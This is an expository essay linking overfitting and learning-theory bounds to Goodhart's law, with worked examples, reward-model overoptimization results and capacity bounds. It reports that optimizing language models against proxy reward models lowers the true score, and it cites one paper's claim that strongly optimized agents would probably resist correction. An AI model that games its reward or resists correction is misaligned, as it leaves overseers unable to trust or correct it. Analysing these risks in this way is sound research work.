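# Overfitting and Learning Theory as a Lens on Goodhart's Law

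## What overfitting and Goodhart's law have in common

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. In a common example, an education ministry wants children to learn (the *goal*) but cannot observe learning directly, so it rewards schools for test scores (the *proxy*). Schools then teach to the test, and scores can rise without a matching rise in learning.

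In machine learning and statistics, overfitting happens when a learning program gets very good at its finite set of examples in ways that do not help with new ones. Researchers in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples, have studied this for decades and have proved many theorems about how large the effect can get. Goodhart's law has far less theory behind it. Majka and El-Mhamdi count only a handful of attempts to formalize it, all of them recent. It is therefore attractive to treat the two as one problem and apply the theorems about overfitting to Goodhart's law.

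### A curve through ten points

Suppose an experimenter reads an instrument at ten dial settings, x = 1, 2, ..., 10. The true relationship is y = x, but each reading has an independent random error with mean 0 and variance 1. The ten readings are the *training sample*. The experimenter wants a curve that predicts future readings at the same settings.

A *loss* scores a single prediction, and lower is better. Here it is the squared difference between the predicted and actual reading. *Empirical risk* is the average loss over the ten training readings. *Population risk* is the average loss over the whole distribution the readings come from, which here means an endless supply of fresh readings at the same ten settings. A curve's *generalization gap* is its population risk minus its empirical risk.

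Now the experimenter fits polynomials of rising degree, each time choosing the coefficients that make empirical risk as small as possible. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole exercise, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Curve | Coefficients | Empirical risk | Population risk | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 9.15 | 9.35 | 0.20 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
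| Degree 4 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Degree 9 | 10 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true relationship is a line, so going from the constant to the line is real learning and sharply lowers both risks. Each further coefficient only lets the curve bend towards the random errors in the sample, which lowers empirical risk by 0.1 and raises population risk by 0.1. The degree-9 curve passes through all ten readings, so its prediction at each setting is the old reading, including its error. A new reading has its own error, so the difference between them has variance 2. This is *overfitting*, a gain on the sample that does not carry over to new data from the same distribution.

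Outside a worked example, nobody knows the population risk, so experimenters usually estimate it with a *holdout*, which is data they keep out of the fitting and use only for checking. The holdout here could be ten more readings. The average loss on them is a fair estimate of population risk, provided that nobody has used them to choose the curve.

### The correspondence, term by term

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the parallel down as equations. They start from a set of candidates, which could be research papers, strategic plans or settings of a neural network's weights. Each candidate ω has a true score G(ω) and a measured score M(ω), and the discrepancy between them is ξ(ω) = M(ω) − G(ω). For a model that learns from examples, the two scores are

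G(ω) = −(average loss of ω over the whole distribution)

M(ω) = −(average loss of ω over the training sample)

The minus signs are needed because a loss should be low and a score high. G is the negative of population risk, and M is the negative of empirical risk. Their difference, ξ, is exactly the generalization gap, so at this level the parallel between overfitting and Goodhart's law is a mathematical identity.

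| Learning from a sample | Goodhart's law | Ten-point example |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | Proxy | Fit to the ten readings |
| Performance on the population | Goal | Fit to fresh readings |
| Generalization gap | Discrepancy between proxy and goal | 0.20 for the constant, 2.00 for degree 9 |
| Training steps, or a richer choice of models | Optimization pressure | Raising the degree |
| Holdout | A direct check on the goal, usually small and costly | Ten more readings |

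The row on optimization pressure is the loosest comparison. In neural network training, pressure might mean the number of training steps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang measure it by selectivity, keeping only the top fraction α of candidates by measured score and letting α shrink towards zero. There is no general rule for converting one measure into the other.

### Sohl-Dickstein's essay

In a November 2022 post on *Jascha's blog*, "Too much efficiency makes everything worse", the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein makes a bolder claim about the parallel. He keeps the blog for ideas too odd or unfinished for an academic paper, and in this post he argues mostly by analogy.

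His opening case is an image classifier that he wants to be accurate on a test set. Training on the test set would be cheating, so he trains on other images. Accuracy is also hard to train for directly, because it is not differentiable and the usual training methods need a gradient, so he trains on a smoother loss. Even careful training therefore uses both a proxy dataset and a proxy objective.

At first the proxy and the goal improve together. Once the useful similarity between them is exhausted, the proxy keeps improving while the goal stands still. If training continues, the goal often gets worse. He is most concerned with this last stage, which he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law: when a measure is optimized effectively enough, the thing it stands for will deteriorate, eventually to well below where it would have been without any optimization. He thinks the pattern extends far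 beyond machine learning, and gives examples that he concedes are "possibly facile": cash bonuses for publications lead to incorrect and trivial papers, and easy access to nutrient-rich food leads to obesity. He also applies some standard remedies for overfitting to institutions, and urges researchers to build formal bridges between results on overfitting and problems in economics and political science. For example, he suggests using a type of bound from learning theory to calculate how much power unions should have, though he admits he is being blithe about the difficulty.

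The main text of the essay calls all this overfitting, but a footnote adds that "It's not simply overfitting", because he uses the word to mean that the proxy gets better than the goal, whether or not the goal gets worse in absolute terms. Another footnote makes the same distinction for the optimizer's curse, the statistical fact that the option with the highest estimated value is likely to be one whose estimate is too high. He writes that the curse explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows, but not why the goal gets worse. He suggests that the cause is a model whose capacity roughly matches the complexity of its task, which he illustrates with three models fitted to ten points, but he calls the current understanding incomplete.

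The footnotes are important because without them, a reader could mistake every theorem about the generalization gap for a theorem about things getting worse.

### Three outcomes

People use "Goodhart" for at least three different results of pushing on a proxy.

In the mildest case, the proxy and the goal both improve, but the proxy improves faster, so the gap between them widens. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest model of this, in which the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, and the goal and the noise are both normally distributed. The expected goal then rises in fixed proportion to the proxy, at a rate equal to the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the goal has three times the variance of the noise, a candidate 4 points above average on the proxy will on average be 3 points above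 average on the goal, and a candidate 12 points above will be 9 points above. The shortfall grows from 1 point to 3, which will disappoint anyone who took the proxy at face value, but choosing the higher scorer was still the right decision. The model is also a counterexample to the claim that the strong version of Goodhart's law always holds, since no amount of optimization in it makes the expected goal fall.

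A second possibility is that the goal stops improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a case where the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, so very large discrepancies are rare but have no upper limit. Once the threshold on the proxy is above 1, every candidate needs some discrepancy to pass. Raising the threshold further selects only for more discrepancy, and the average goal among the candidates that pass stays constant. That average is close to the best available if the discrepancy is small, but only about one half, the same as picking at random, if it is very large.

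The goal can also fall as the proxy improves. The degree-9 curve is a small example, with a population risk of 2.00 against 1.20 for the line. Gao and colleagues observed a fall in a much larger system, when they optimized language models' outputs against a *reward model*, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label the training data for the proxy reward models. This let them measure the goal at every stage. The gold score rose at first and then declined as optimization against the proxy continued, which they call *overoptimization*. They also point out that the normal-noise model cannot produce this decline, because in that model the goal goes up whenever the proxy does. Overoptimization must therefore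 involve some further mechanism.

In the ten-point table, the gap doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 when the fit changes from a constant to a line, while predictions get far better. In the fits after the line, the gap keeps growing but predictions get worse. The size of the gap alone therefore can't tell us whether predictions are getting better or worse.

Published definitions of "weak" and "strong" Goodhart differ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) classify by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers, calling it "weak" when the correlation is near zero and "strong" when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also consider the expected value of the goal. They use "strong" when it approaches its minimum, "weak" when it stays below a bound that is less than its maximum, and "benign" when it still approaches its maximum even though the correlation fades. Normal noise therefore gives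 a very weak Goodhart's law in the first paper and a benign one in the second, although the underlying mathematics is the same. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), "strong" means that the correlation turns negative and further optimization lowers the expected goal. Sohl-Dickstein's "strong version" has a stricter condition, that the outcome is worse than doing nothing.

### Is overfitting an instance of Goodhart's law?

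Gao and colleagues think one can see overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is a score on a finite set of samples, while the actual objective also includes how well the result generalizes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the same view, and their equations support it.

A commenter on *Tests make creating AI hard*, a forum post about how fixed tests distort AI research, makes the stronger claim that overfitting "is the same thing as goodhart's law". The commenter infers that when an inaccurate model helps, it does so by stopping people from trying too hard. Another commenter replies that Goodhart's law is broader, because although one of its mechanisms resembles overfitting, the standard examples include adversaries who are trying to break the proxy in a way that does not occur in overfitting.

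The critic denies that overfitting and Goodhart's law are identical, while Gao and colleagues and El-Mhamdi and Hoang claim only that one is a case of the other. On the definitions above, both positions are true. But the point about adversaries means that theorems from learning theory may not apply to Goodhart's law. Fitting a curve to the ten readings does not change them, but teachers change their lessons when a ministry starts counting test scores. The standard guarantees of learning theory assume that new data come from the same distribution as the sample, and people who respond to the proxy can break that assumption.

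Some of the trouble also comes from differing definitions. Sohl-Dickstein uses "overfitting" for the gap alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define it as fitting the training data to the point where it becomes counterproductive, so a fall in the goal is already part of their definition. Placing overfitting in the family also explains less than it seems to, because most of their results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. That assumption fails in the ten-point example, where, from the line onwards, the curves with larger gaps also predict worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say that their discussion falls short of explaining overfitting.

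In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds: regressional (selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise), extremal (selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds), causal (the regulator's own action breaks the relationship) and adversarial (an agent with different goals breaks it). Overfitting closely resembles some regressional and extremal cases, but no adversarial ones.

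## Sampling error and misspecified objectives

The experimenter with the ten readings was using *empirical risk minimization*, which means choosing a set of candidate models and picking the one with the lowest empirical risk. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) describes empirical risk as a "sample-average proxy for the population risk", so learning theorists already call it a proxy.

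A ministry that rewards test scores faces sampling error, since any test contains only a few of the questions it could have included. Its objective may also be misspecified, because even a test with every possible question might not measure what the ministry means by learning. More data reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct a misspecified objective.

### Three sources of excess risk

Write L(f) for the population risk of a model f. Four models matter:

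- f_best has the lowest population risk of any model at all.
- f_class has the lowest population risk among the candidates.
- f_sample has the lowest *empirical* risk among the candidates.
- f_out is the model that the training program returns, which is usually only close to f_sample.

*Excess risk* is L(f_out) − L(f_best), the amount by which the returned model is worse than the best possible one. Adding and subtracting the risks of the two models in between splits it into three parts:

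L(f_out) − L(f_best) = [L(f_class) − L(f_best)] + [L(f_sample) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_out) − L(f_sample)]

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, which comes from restricting the candidates. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from minimizing risk on a sample instead of the population. Statisticians had long worked with these two. Bottou and Bousquet added the third, the *optimization error*, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007) to account for programs that stop before they reach the minimum.

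In the ten-point example the experimenter solves for the coefficients exactly, so the optimization error is zero. The true line has a population risk of 1, which is the variance of a fresh reading's error. Subtracting 1 from each population risk therefore gives the excess risk:

| Curve | Approximation error | Estimation error, 10 readings | Excess risk, 10 readings | Estimation error, 100 readings |
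|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.25 | 0.10 | 8.35 | 0.01 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Degree 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Degree 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Taking ten readings at each setting instead of one cuts the estimation error by a factor of ten, but the constant's approximation error stays at 8.25. Only a richer set of candidates can reduce approximation error, and it usually raises estimation error.

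Optimization error shrinks with more computing time. A larger sample makes each pass over the data more expensive, so, as *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) points out, the same optimization error then costs more to reach. Bottou and Bousquet argue that reaching a very small one is often a waste. For models with d adjustable parameters and n training examples, their simplest bound is

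estimation error + optimization error ≤ c × (√(d/n) + ρ)

where c is a constant and ρ is how far above its minimum the program leaves the empirical risk. Once ρ is well below √(d/n), further optimization hardly improves the bound. They also compare four training algorithms under a fixed time budget, assuming a convex loss. The two stochastic methods, which update the model after looking at a single random example, are the worst at minimizing empirical risk and the best at reaching low population risk, because their cheap steps leave time to process more data. So a weaker optimizer of the proxy can do better on the goal, although the reason here is the computing budget and not any harm from pushing the proxy further.

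Researchers differ on where to measure optimization error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) measures it on the empirical risk, where it can never be negative. Bottou and Bousquet measure it on the population risk, where it can. Suppose a program fitting a degree-9 curve stops at the best-fitting straight line. Its empirical risk is 0.80 when it could have been 0, but its population risk is 1.20 instead of 2.00, so its optimization error is 0.80 by the first measure and −0.80 by the second. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the population version but lists all three terms as nonnegative. This is a mistake, and it is at odds with the paper's later recommendation to stop optimization early, which reduces population risk only when optimization error is negative.

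### Adding the intended loss

So far L has been the thing that matters. Now let J(f) be the loss that people actually care about, averaged over the same population and expressed on the same scale. (A deployed model can change that population, which is a separate problem.) L is misspecified if it differs from J. Let Δ be the largest absolute difference between J(f) and L(f) over all the candidates, and let f_J be the candidate with the lowest J. Then

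J(f_out) − J(f_J) = [J(f_out) − L(f_out)] + [L(f_out) − L(f_J)] + [L(f_J) − J(f_J)]

The first and last brackets are each at most Δ. The middle one is at most the excess risk on L, because L(f_J) cannot be below the lowest possible L. This gives

shortfall on J ≤ excess risk on L + 2Δ

Bottou and Bousquet bound the estimation error with the same argument, using empirical risk in place of L and population risk in place of J. The same inequality covers both sampling error and misspecification, but the largest gap behaves differently in the two cases. In their setting, the expected gap between empirical and population risk shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n), because each example is an independent draw from the population and the errors average out. The misspecification gap Δ does not depend on n, because J and L are both averages over the whole population. A larger sample only gives a more precise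 estimate of L.

Suppose a spam filter agrees with the labels on 80% of a test sample. If its makers finished the filter before drawing the sample, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.13 for 100,000. If they used the sample to pick the best of many filters, they would need a wider margin of error. Now suppose that 5% of the mail is newsletters that people want to receive, but the annotators labelled them all as spam and the filter has learned to do the same. Its true accuracy is then 75%.

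| Test examples | Standard error (points) | Labelling bias (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5 | 6.4 | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 5 | 5.2 | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 5 | 5.0 | 79.8% to 80.2% |

Only the widest interval contains the true figure of 75%. With more data, the makers become more confident in the wrong number.

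The problem gets worse if they use the score to choose between filters. Suppose a rival filter lets the newsletters through and is right about 84% of all mail. The annotators labelled the newsletters as spam, so the rival's measured accuracy tends towards 79%. With enough data, the first filter scores higher, at 80%, and choosing it loses users 9 points of accuracy. Δ is 5 points here, so the bound allowed a loss of up to 10. If each filter is tested on its own 1,000 examples, the rival scores higher by chance about 29% of the time. With 100,000 examples each, that practically never happens.

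The bound can also be much too pessimistic. If the annotators' mistakes had added the same 5 points to every filter's score, the ranking would have stayed the same and following it would have lost nothing. The loss depends on how much the difference between J and L varies among the candidates. More labels from the same annotators will not reveal this variation, but a few hundred labels from the people who receive the mail probably would.

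### A wrong objective that does no harm

Engineers often deliberately train classifiers on the wrong objective. They want few mistakes, but for many kinds of model, finding the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample is computationally intractable, so they minimize a more convenient *surrogate loss* instead. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out when minimizing the expected surrogate loss also minimizes the probability of a mistake.

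In their setting there are two labels, +1 and −1. The model outputs a number f(x), whose sign is its prediction. Multiplying f(x) by the correct label gives the *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right. The true loss, the one people care about, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A common surrogate is the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or 0 if that would be negative. A margin of −2 gives a hinge loss of 3 and a margin of −100 gives 101, while the true loss is 1 in both cases. The surrogate can differ from the true loss by any amount, so Δ has no upper limit and the bound in the last section is useless.

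The proof instead compares the two losses one input at a time. Take an input whose label is +1 in 70% of cases, so the right prediction is positive. The lowest expected hinge loss is 0.6, at f(x) = 1. When f(x) is zero or negative, the lowest is 1, at f(x) = 0. A wrong prediction therefore raises the expected hinge loss by at least 0.4, which equals the increase in the error rate from 30% to 70%.

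A surrogate is *classification-calibrated* if the wrong sign always costs strictly more in this way, for every input whose label is not a 50–50 coin flip. For any such surrogate and any data distribution, Bartlett and colleagues prove that

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate risk

where they measure both excesses against the best that any function could achieve. ψ depends on the surrogate. It is zero at zero and positive above it, so pushing the surrogate risk down to its minimum forces the error rate down to its minimum too. The strength of the guarantee varies:

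| Surrogate loss | ψ(θ) | Largest possible excess error when excess surrogate risk is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 1 point |
| Truncated quadratic (the hinge loss squared) | θ² | 10 points |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14 points |

These are worst cases, and the bounds for the last two improve if few inputs have labels close to a coin flip.

A convex surrogate loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and has a negative slope there. A loss can look reasonable and still fail this test. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2m) when the margin m is zero or negative, and e^(−m) when it is positive. This loss is strictly convex and always falls as the margin grows, but its slope changes abruptly at zero. As a result, the output that minimizes expected loss is exactly 0 for every input whose chance of being +1 lies between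 1/3 and 2/3. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the classifier gives the same output for an input with a 40% chance of being +1 as for one with a 60% chance.

The theorem covers only binary classification, and it measures risk against the best of all measurable functions. If the candidate set is too narrow to get near the lowest surrogate risk, the right-hand side stays large and the guarantee is weak. Both losses also use the same labels, so training the spam filter with a calibrated surrogate would make it agree with the annotators' wrong answer about newsletters.

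Most proxies have no such theorem because nobody can write the goal as a formula. Bartlett and colleagues had exact formulas for both losses, as functions of the same prediction and label, so they could compare them at every input. No such formula exists for whether a child has learned something or whether an answer was helpful. Usually the best available evidence is that the proxy and the goal were positively correlated in past cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that such a correlation does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the goal.

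### From nonzero error to a limit on optimization

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David build a safety argument on the three-way split of error. What they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption holds that training produces a model that minimizes the population objective. They say this is false in any realistic setting, because approximation, estimation and optimization errors are all nonzero. The objective itself is also misspecified, since human preferences are vague, depend on context and are often inconsistent. Some discrepancy between the trained system and its developers' intent is therefore unavoidable.

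The paper also draws on results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, in which the effect of strong optimization depends on how often very large discrepancies between the proxy and the goal occur, known as the tail of the discrepancy. No one can measure this tail for a goal that can't be written down. The paper argues that it is probably heavy for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow in the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. It describes a regime in which further optimization lowers the goal as a "plausible default". It argues for limiting optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity, because no one can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm and because strongly optimized agents would probably resist correction.

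The first half of this argument is right, but it establishes little, because a nonzero error is compatible with almost any outcome. In the normal-noise model, the proxy is wrong about practically every candidate, yet the expected goal value still rises as long as optimization continues. The bound on J also limits the possible harm. If the discrepancy never exceeds Δ, even a perfect optimizer of L ends up at most 2Δ worse than the best candidate, so unlimited harm requires an unlimited discrepancy.

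The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption about tails, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows for errors that are independent of the goal. If very large errors are rare enough and the goal has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher proxy scores raises the expected goal without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal eventually falls back to its level before optimization. It can fall below that level only if something else goes wrong, such as the error depending on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which extreme errors are most common among the worst candidates, so the expected goal falls without limit.

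It is still unclear which case describes real systems. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring. But they also think that the error and the goal are probably not independent in practice. If so, their optimistic theorem does not apply. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives a reason to expect heavy tails but does not measure them. Its "plausible default" is a judgement about how to act when the tails are unknown. That judgement may well be sensible if the harm would be irreversible, but it does not follow from the error decomposition.

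*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives another argument for a limit, one that does not depend on tails. It models how much information a proxy carries about the true reward. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe unless that amount is astronomical. But for any positive amount, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on current performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It supports the idea that a useful limit exists, but a developer would still have to find it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* has the same difficulty, since developers who cannot locate the turning point in advance cannot know how large a safety margin to leave before it.

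## Model capacity as a measure of optimization power

Limiting optimization requires a way to measure it. Learning theorists usually start with *capacity*, the richness of the set of models or outputs a search can choose from. A search with more candidates has more chances to find one that scores well by luck.

### Searching a fixed list

Suppose the makers of a spam filter write down m candidate filters and then draw n labelled messages to test them on. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For any one filter, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages, limits the chance of a misleading sample:

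P(|population risk − empirical risk| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The makers don't know in advance which filter will win, so they need a limit that holds for all m at once. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Mathematicians call this the *union bound*. It means that the chance of any filter having a gap above ε is at most 2me^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

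every gap ≤ √(ln(2m/δ) / (2n))

The table uses 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05. For comparison, the last column shows how far above 50% the best filter would score on the sample, on average, if every filter guessed at random, independently of the others.

| Candidates | Limit on every gap (points) | Luck of the best worthless filter (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 7.7 |

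A list a thousand times longer adds only about 2 points to the limit, because large gaps are rare for any single filter. With 1,000 candidates, each filter can have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of breaking the limit. With a million, that chance has to fall to 1 in 20 million, and widening the limit from 7.3 to 9.4 points is enough. The makers could also keep the 7.3-point limit by testing on about 1,650 messages instead of 1,000.

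The last column shows that the bound is not very loose when the candidate filters are unrelated. If many filters make nearly the same mistakes, the union bound counts the same unlucky samples repeatedly, and the true probability of a large gap is much lower than the bound.

### Infinite classes

Most models have adjustable real numbers, so the list of candidates is infinite and the formula above is useless. But two classifiers that give the same labels to all n messages have the same empirical risk, so we only need to count the different labellings the class can produce.

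The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen. A class with VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. For lines and 1,000 points, this is about 744 million, compared with 2^1000 conceivable labellings. The logarithm of the number of labellings the class can produce replaces ln m in the bound, with somewhat larger constants.

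In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that a finite capacity of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every candidate and every possible data distribution. They also warn against using the number of parameters as a substitute. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

*Rademacher complexity* measures capacity on the actual sample. Flip a fair coin for each of the n examples and write down +1 or −1. Then find the candidate whose outputs, also +1 or −1, agree best with the coin flips, and average over many rounds of flipping:

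R = average over random signs σ of [ max over f in the class of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

R is 0 for a single fixed candidate and 1 for a class that can produce every labelling. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) states the standard bound. When the loss counts mistakes, this bound implies that, with high probability, no candidate's generalization gap exceeds R plus a term proportional to 1/√n.

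Nobody can predict coin flips, so any agreement with them is a fit to noise. For the thousand worthless filters, R is about 0.10, so the best one matches about 55% of the flips, the same 5-point gain from luck as in the table. R is therefore close to a direct measure of how far a search could exploit noise in its proxy if it searched the whole class perfectly and there was nothing real to learn.

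### Optimization power in bits

Writers on AI risk measure optimization power differently. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved. Its optimization power in bits is log₂(1/share), so reaching the best millionth of outcomes takes about 20 bits. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's selectivity, the top fraction α that passes a threshold, is the same quantity as Yudkowsky's share.

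Capacity measures how many options are available before the search starts, while Yudkowsky's bits measure how improbable the result is. The two can be compared directly when the outcomes are m equally weighted candidates. The best candidate is one outcome in m, so a search of the list can achieve at most log₂ m bits. The ln m in the union bound is this maximum multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. A search that settles for a middling candidate out of a million exerts only about 1 bit, although the capacity is the same as if it had chosen the best.

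Yudkowsky's measure depends on how one weights the outcomes. A wiki summary quoted in a later rerun of the post measures against the chance that the goals would be fulfilled without the optimizer. By that baseline, a result that would have happened anyway counts for almost no bits, however rare it is among conceivable outcomes. The measure also leaves out the sample size, which strongly affects overfitting. Choosing freely among a million candidates, or 20 bits, can overfit by up to 30 points on 100 examples but only 0.3 points on a million examples. And since the measure ranks outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences, 20 bits of progress on a proxy count the same whether the true goal rises or falls.

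### Networks that fit random labels

Capacity works well as a measure for short lists and straight lines. It works badly for neural networks, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed with a simple experiment. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Then they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. These are two of their networks, without explicit regularization:

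| Network | Parameters | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would score 10% on the test. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

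A class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity near 1, so the bound permits a gap of 100 points. The actual gap for the Inception network was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Any measure that depends only on the class and the images has to give the same value in both cases. The one-hidden-layer network also has fewer parameters than Inception and a much larger gap on true labels. (Test error can even fall again when a class grows beyond the size needed for a perfect fit.)

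Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiment counts against the idea that training only reaches a small, simple part of the class, because a simple set of reachable models could not have fitted the random labels. Regularization does not explain the result either. Turning on random cropping and weight decay, two common ways to discourage overfitting, raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

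### The dispute over uniform convergence

All the capacity bounds above rely on *uniform convergence*, meaning that they limit the gap for every candidate in the class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases where this approach fails to explain generalization even after removing every model that the training program never returns for the kind of data at hand.

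In their simplest case, each input has a few informative coordinates and a very large number of noise coordinates. A linear classifier takes one training step from zero. Its score for an input, counted as positive when it points to the correct label, has two parts:

| Input | Informative part | Noise part (approximate) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
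| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier has memorized the noise in its training examples. The noise in a new example is almost unrelated to that noise, so the classifier still gets nearly all new examples right. But it gets every training example wrong when the example's noise is reversed. The noise is symmetric around zero, so a dataset of these reversed examples is as likely as the original training set.

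A uniform bound has to cover such pairs. The analyst may ignore a small fraction δ of possible datasets, but must ignore the same datasets for every model, so some classifier and its reversed dataset always remain. The classifier's population risk is close to 0 and its empirical risk on that dataset is 1, so the bound on their difference has to be close to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar bad dataset for a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to tell two concentric spheres apart.

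The classifier that causes the problem does worse on the sample than on the population, which is the reverse of overfitting, so the example is less damaging to learning theory than it first appears. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a bound that limited only overfitting, but answer that existing techniques limit gaps in both directions and that bounds which look one-sided have the same problem. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularization, and offer their account of practical deep networks as a conjecture. Leroux and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning.

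It also does not contradict the theorem that finite capacity is necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the theorem is about learnability in general, whereas the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained model. For linear regression with more coefficients than examples, the stand-in is the model that the same procedure would have produced from labels without noise. The paper uses uniform convergence to bound the gap between the stand-in's training and test error, then separately estimates how far the real model differs from the stand-in. It also proves that no useful uniform bound covers the real model directly, so uniform convergence is only part of its explanation.

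### Norms, margins and compression

Other researchers replaced the number of parameters with the size of the weights, relative to the margin by which the network classifies its training examples correctly. Nagarajan and Kolter tested two bounds based on this measure on handwritten digits, updating the network after every example. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds grew by a factor of almost 5. The bounds behaved better when each update used more examples.

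Broader comparisons of complexity measures were also discouraging. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks and found some promising measures and some surprising failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures across many experimental settings. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

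Compression has done better. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a bound known for decades already handles the random-label experiment. Before seeing the data, give each candidate h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

population risk ≤ empirical risk + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

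With m candidates of equal weight, this is a one-sided version of the bound for a fixed list. Giving more weight to candidates with short descriptions makes the penalty depend on the trained model's compressed size, however large the class is. With 50,000 training examples, a compressed file of about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, gives a penalty of 10 points. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes will almost certainly need at least 166,000 bits, which makes the penalty over 100 points, so the bound can separate the two halves of the experiment.

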